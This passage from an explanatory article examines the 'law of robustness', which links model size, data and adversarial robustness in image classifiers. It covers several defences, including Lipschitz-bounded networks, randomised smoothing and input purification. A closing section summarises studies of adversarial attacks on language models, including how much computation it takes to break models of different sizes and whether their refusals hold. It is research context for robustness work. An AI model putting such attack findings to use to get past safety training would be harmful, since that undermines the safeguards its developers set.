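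The comparison changes when n counts the largest network's own training images. It trained mainly on the 1.3 billion web images, so it has fewer parameters than training images, and even with d = 40 its parameter count is about fifty times smaller than nd. Measured by p/(nd), it is further from the law's requirement than networks trained only on the benchmark's images, yet it is the most robust in the table. This is hard to explain unless models can be robust without fitting the noise in their training data. The comparison is only rough, because Wang and colleagues trained the network mostly to match images with captions, a task the theorem doesn't cover.

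The tenfold increase in size over the smaller networks does not explain the whole gain either. Wang and colleagues trained another transformer in the same way, with at most about two thirds as many parameters, and it reached 69.8%, only 1.2 points below the larger one.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a steeper trend across vision models, with the failure rate falling by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But that rate is an average over random noise, masks and image corruptions, not the result of a search for the worst small change. The models also differ in much besides size, so the trend is weak evidence for or against the law.

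The forecast is also difficult to test because Bubeck and Sellke do not define a "good" robust model. The best network in the table still loses 13 points under attack, and the 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel compared average only 46.7% accuracy under attack. Accuracy under small changes also doesn't capture other failures. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures that made pairs of robust classifiers disagree with high confidence, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On pictures designed to make them disagree with another model, the first four networks in the table matched people's choices only 49–51% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

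### The case for about n parameters

Wu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. Their bound for all bounded data lacks the factor d, so they argue that order n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. They recommend a model with about as many parameters as the dataset has examples, or slightly more.

However, a weaker lower bound is not evidence that small models succeed, and the original law still holds for data that do concentrate. Wu and colleagues claim the bound is tight, citing a two-layer network from Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj's paper. But that result counts neurons, and converting it to parameters restores the factor of d.

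They also cite practical experience, where their figures for a robust fit work out to 20 parameters per image on CIFAR-10 and about 1 to 10 on ImageNet. These figures don't show which view is right. If CIFAR-10's effective dimension d is 20, for example, then nd is one million, the same number of parameters that they consider enough. When d is only 10 or 40, the difference between n and nd is no larger than the uncertainty from the noise level, the radius and the bits per weight.

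A better test would keep n fixed and vary the dimension d. The experiments of Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj on random data come close, since their smaller networks had about 10n parameters at every d and grew steeper roughly as √d. This supports the factor d for isoperimetric data. The same test is harder to run on photographs, because changing their dimension also changes the task.

On the order of n parameters may therefore be enough for real images, but only because of how images are distributed. Wu and colleagues' theorem allows this but does not prove it.

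### More and better data

Under the law, more data makes a smooth fit harder, because nd grows with n. Yet more data is among the most reliable ways to improve robust accuracy at a fixed model size. Wang and colleagues trained the same transformer, ViT-L/16, on increasingly large datasets and tested it against a 20-step attack with changes of up to 4/255.

| Training data | Images seen in training, counting repeats | Robust accuracy |
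|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.28 million images | 294 million | 54.7% |
| Plus ImageNet-21K | 294 million | 56.1% |
| Plus ImageNet-21K | 827 million | 58.3% |
| Plus 400 million web images | 2.6 billion | 62.2% |

The second row isolates the effect of more varied images, since the amount of training is the same. Across all four rows, the gain is 7.5 points with no added parameters. By comparison, on the 1.28 million images, replacing ViT-B/16 with the larger ViT-L/16 added 2.2 points, and replacing ViT-L/16 with the still larger ViT-H/14 added only 0.2. On ImageNet-21K, going from ViT-L/16 to ViT-H/14 added 2.2 points, so larger networks need more data to show their advantage.

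None of this contradicts the law. A network of fixed size can memorise less of a larger dataset, so its training error moves closer to the noise level, and the law, which applies only to models that fit the noise, no longer restricts its smoothness.

Labels from a classifier have a similar effect. Such a label is a fixed function of the image, so it adds no noise in the theorem's sense, even when it is wrong. Suppose 50,000 images have a noise level σ² of 0.13, and someone adds 500,000 images labelled by a classifier. The average noise level falls by a factor of 11 while n grows by the same factor, so the number of parameters needed for smooth interpolation, σ²nd, stays the same. The model still has to learn the classifier's function, which may be complicated.

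### Networks with a small Lipschitz constant by design

Another approach is to build a network that cannot be steep. If each layer multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves distances, and then applies a function with slope at most 1, no layer can push two inputs further apart, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues explain that one evaluation of such a network is enough to certify a radius for each prediction.

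This approach satisfies the second premise by construction, so the law instead limits how well the network can fit the data. If such a network has far fewer than nd parameters, it cannot match noisy labels with a wide margin, whatever the training method. It can still be accurate if the true classes are far enough apart. The approach is therefore consistent with the law and gives up the first premise.

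In practice, these networks still benefit from size. Hu and colleagues scaled theirs to 1 to 2 billion parameters, and its certified accuracy on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 1 was up to 8 points higher than that of earlier networks of this type. That is about 800 to 1,600 parameters for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million images. If the law's constants were close to 1, this would be enough to fit noisy labels smoothly as long as the effective dimension is below about 800. Capacity may matter more here than in ordinary networks, because a network that can't be steep has fewer ways to fit its data.

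### Removing perturbations before classification

Some defences clean the input before classifying it, for example by using a generative model to replace it with a similar image without the attacker's changes. RobustBench warns that defences with random steps or an optimisation loop often hinder gradient-based attacks without making the model much more robust. It makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees.

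The law applies to the cleaning step and the classifier together, as a single function of the input. If developers fix the cleaning step before they draw the training data, its parameters don't count toward p, the number of adjustable parameters. This holds for a generative model of any size. But even with cleaning, the combined function can fit noisy labels smoothly only if p is large enough.

Randomised smoothing, a defence with a provable guarantee, averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input. If the original output lies between −1 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s in each coordinate, the averaged function has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.8/s, however steep the original was. Under the law of robustness, fitting 60,000 random labels in 784 dimensions with a million parameters requires a Lipschitz constant of at least about 6.9, ignoring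 constants and logarithms. By this estimate, once s exceeds about 0.12, the averaged function cannot fit those labels, even if the original classifier had memorised them perfectly.

A small classifier can therefore become robust this way, as long as the average keeps the real differences between classes. The method avoids the first premise and evaluates the network many times per input instead of using more parameters.

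### More computation at test time

Developers can also use more computation on each input without changing the weights. Singh, Croce and Hein found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that adversarially trained networks become more robust when they process test images at a higher resolution. Wang and colleagues list results for one of these networks, which has 198 million parameters. Raising the test resolution from 224 to 320 pixels per side increased its accuracy from 57.7% to 59.4% against changes of up to 4/255 per colour value, and from 47.0% to 56.2% against changes of Euclidean length 2.

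Part of the second gain may come from how the budget is measured. The larger image has twice as many pixels, so as a vector it is about 1.4 times as long, and a change of length 2 is smaller relative to it. The gain was only 1.7 points under the per-pixel budget, which does not shrink in this way.

Extra computation can't replace parameters for fitting noise smoothly either. A network with p weights of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(16p) functions, however long they take to evaluate, and the law's proof depends only on the number of functions. Extra computation can still help a model that doesn't fit the noise make better use of what it has learned.

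### Language models

Published results on language models' resistance to attacks vary with the type of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Breaking the larger models took up to 20 times as much computation, but attacks succeeded about as often at every size. Among models that score the quality of text, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that one with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than versions with 1 and 8 billion. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports a clearer benefit of capacity across 21 models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, but only for models that already perform the task well. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found that attacks succeeded less often on larger BERT and RoBERTa models but more often on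 larger GPT-2 models. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) summarises earlier experiments as showing a weak benefit of size. The benefit becomes clearer with adversarial training, though mostly against the type of attack used in training. *FLUKE* (2025) tested harmless edits to maths problems and found large gains in robustness between 8 and 70 billion parameters but little beyond that.

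The law doesn't directly predict any of these trends. It concerns small changes to a numerical input, whereas an attacker on a language model replaces or adds whole words, and the new text isn't a short distance from the original in any natural sense. Nobody has shown that text satisfies isoperimetry, and large-scale pretraining probably doesn't push training error below the noise level. Whether a model refuses a harmful request also depends on what its developers trained it to refuse. von Berg and colleagues suggest that their version of the law suits transformers because it doesn't need a Lipschitz score, but it still assumes isoperimetric inputs and a training error below the best achievable error on new data.
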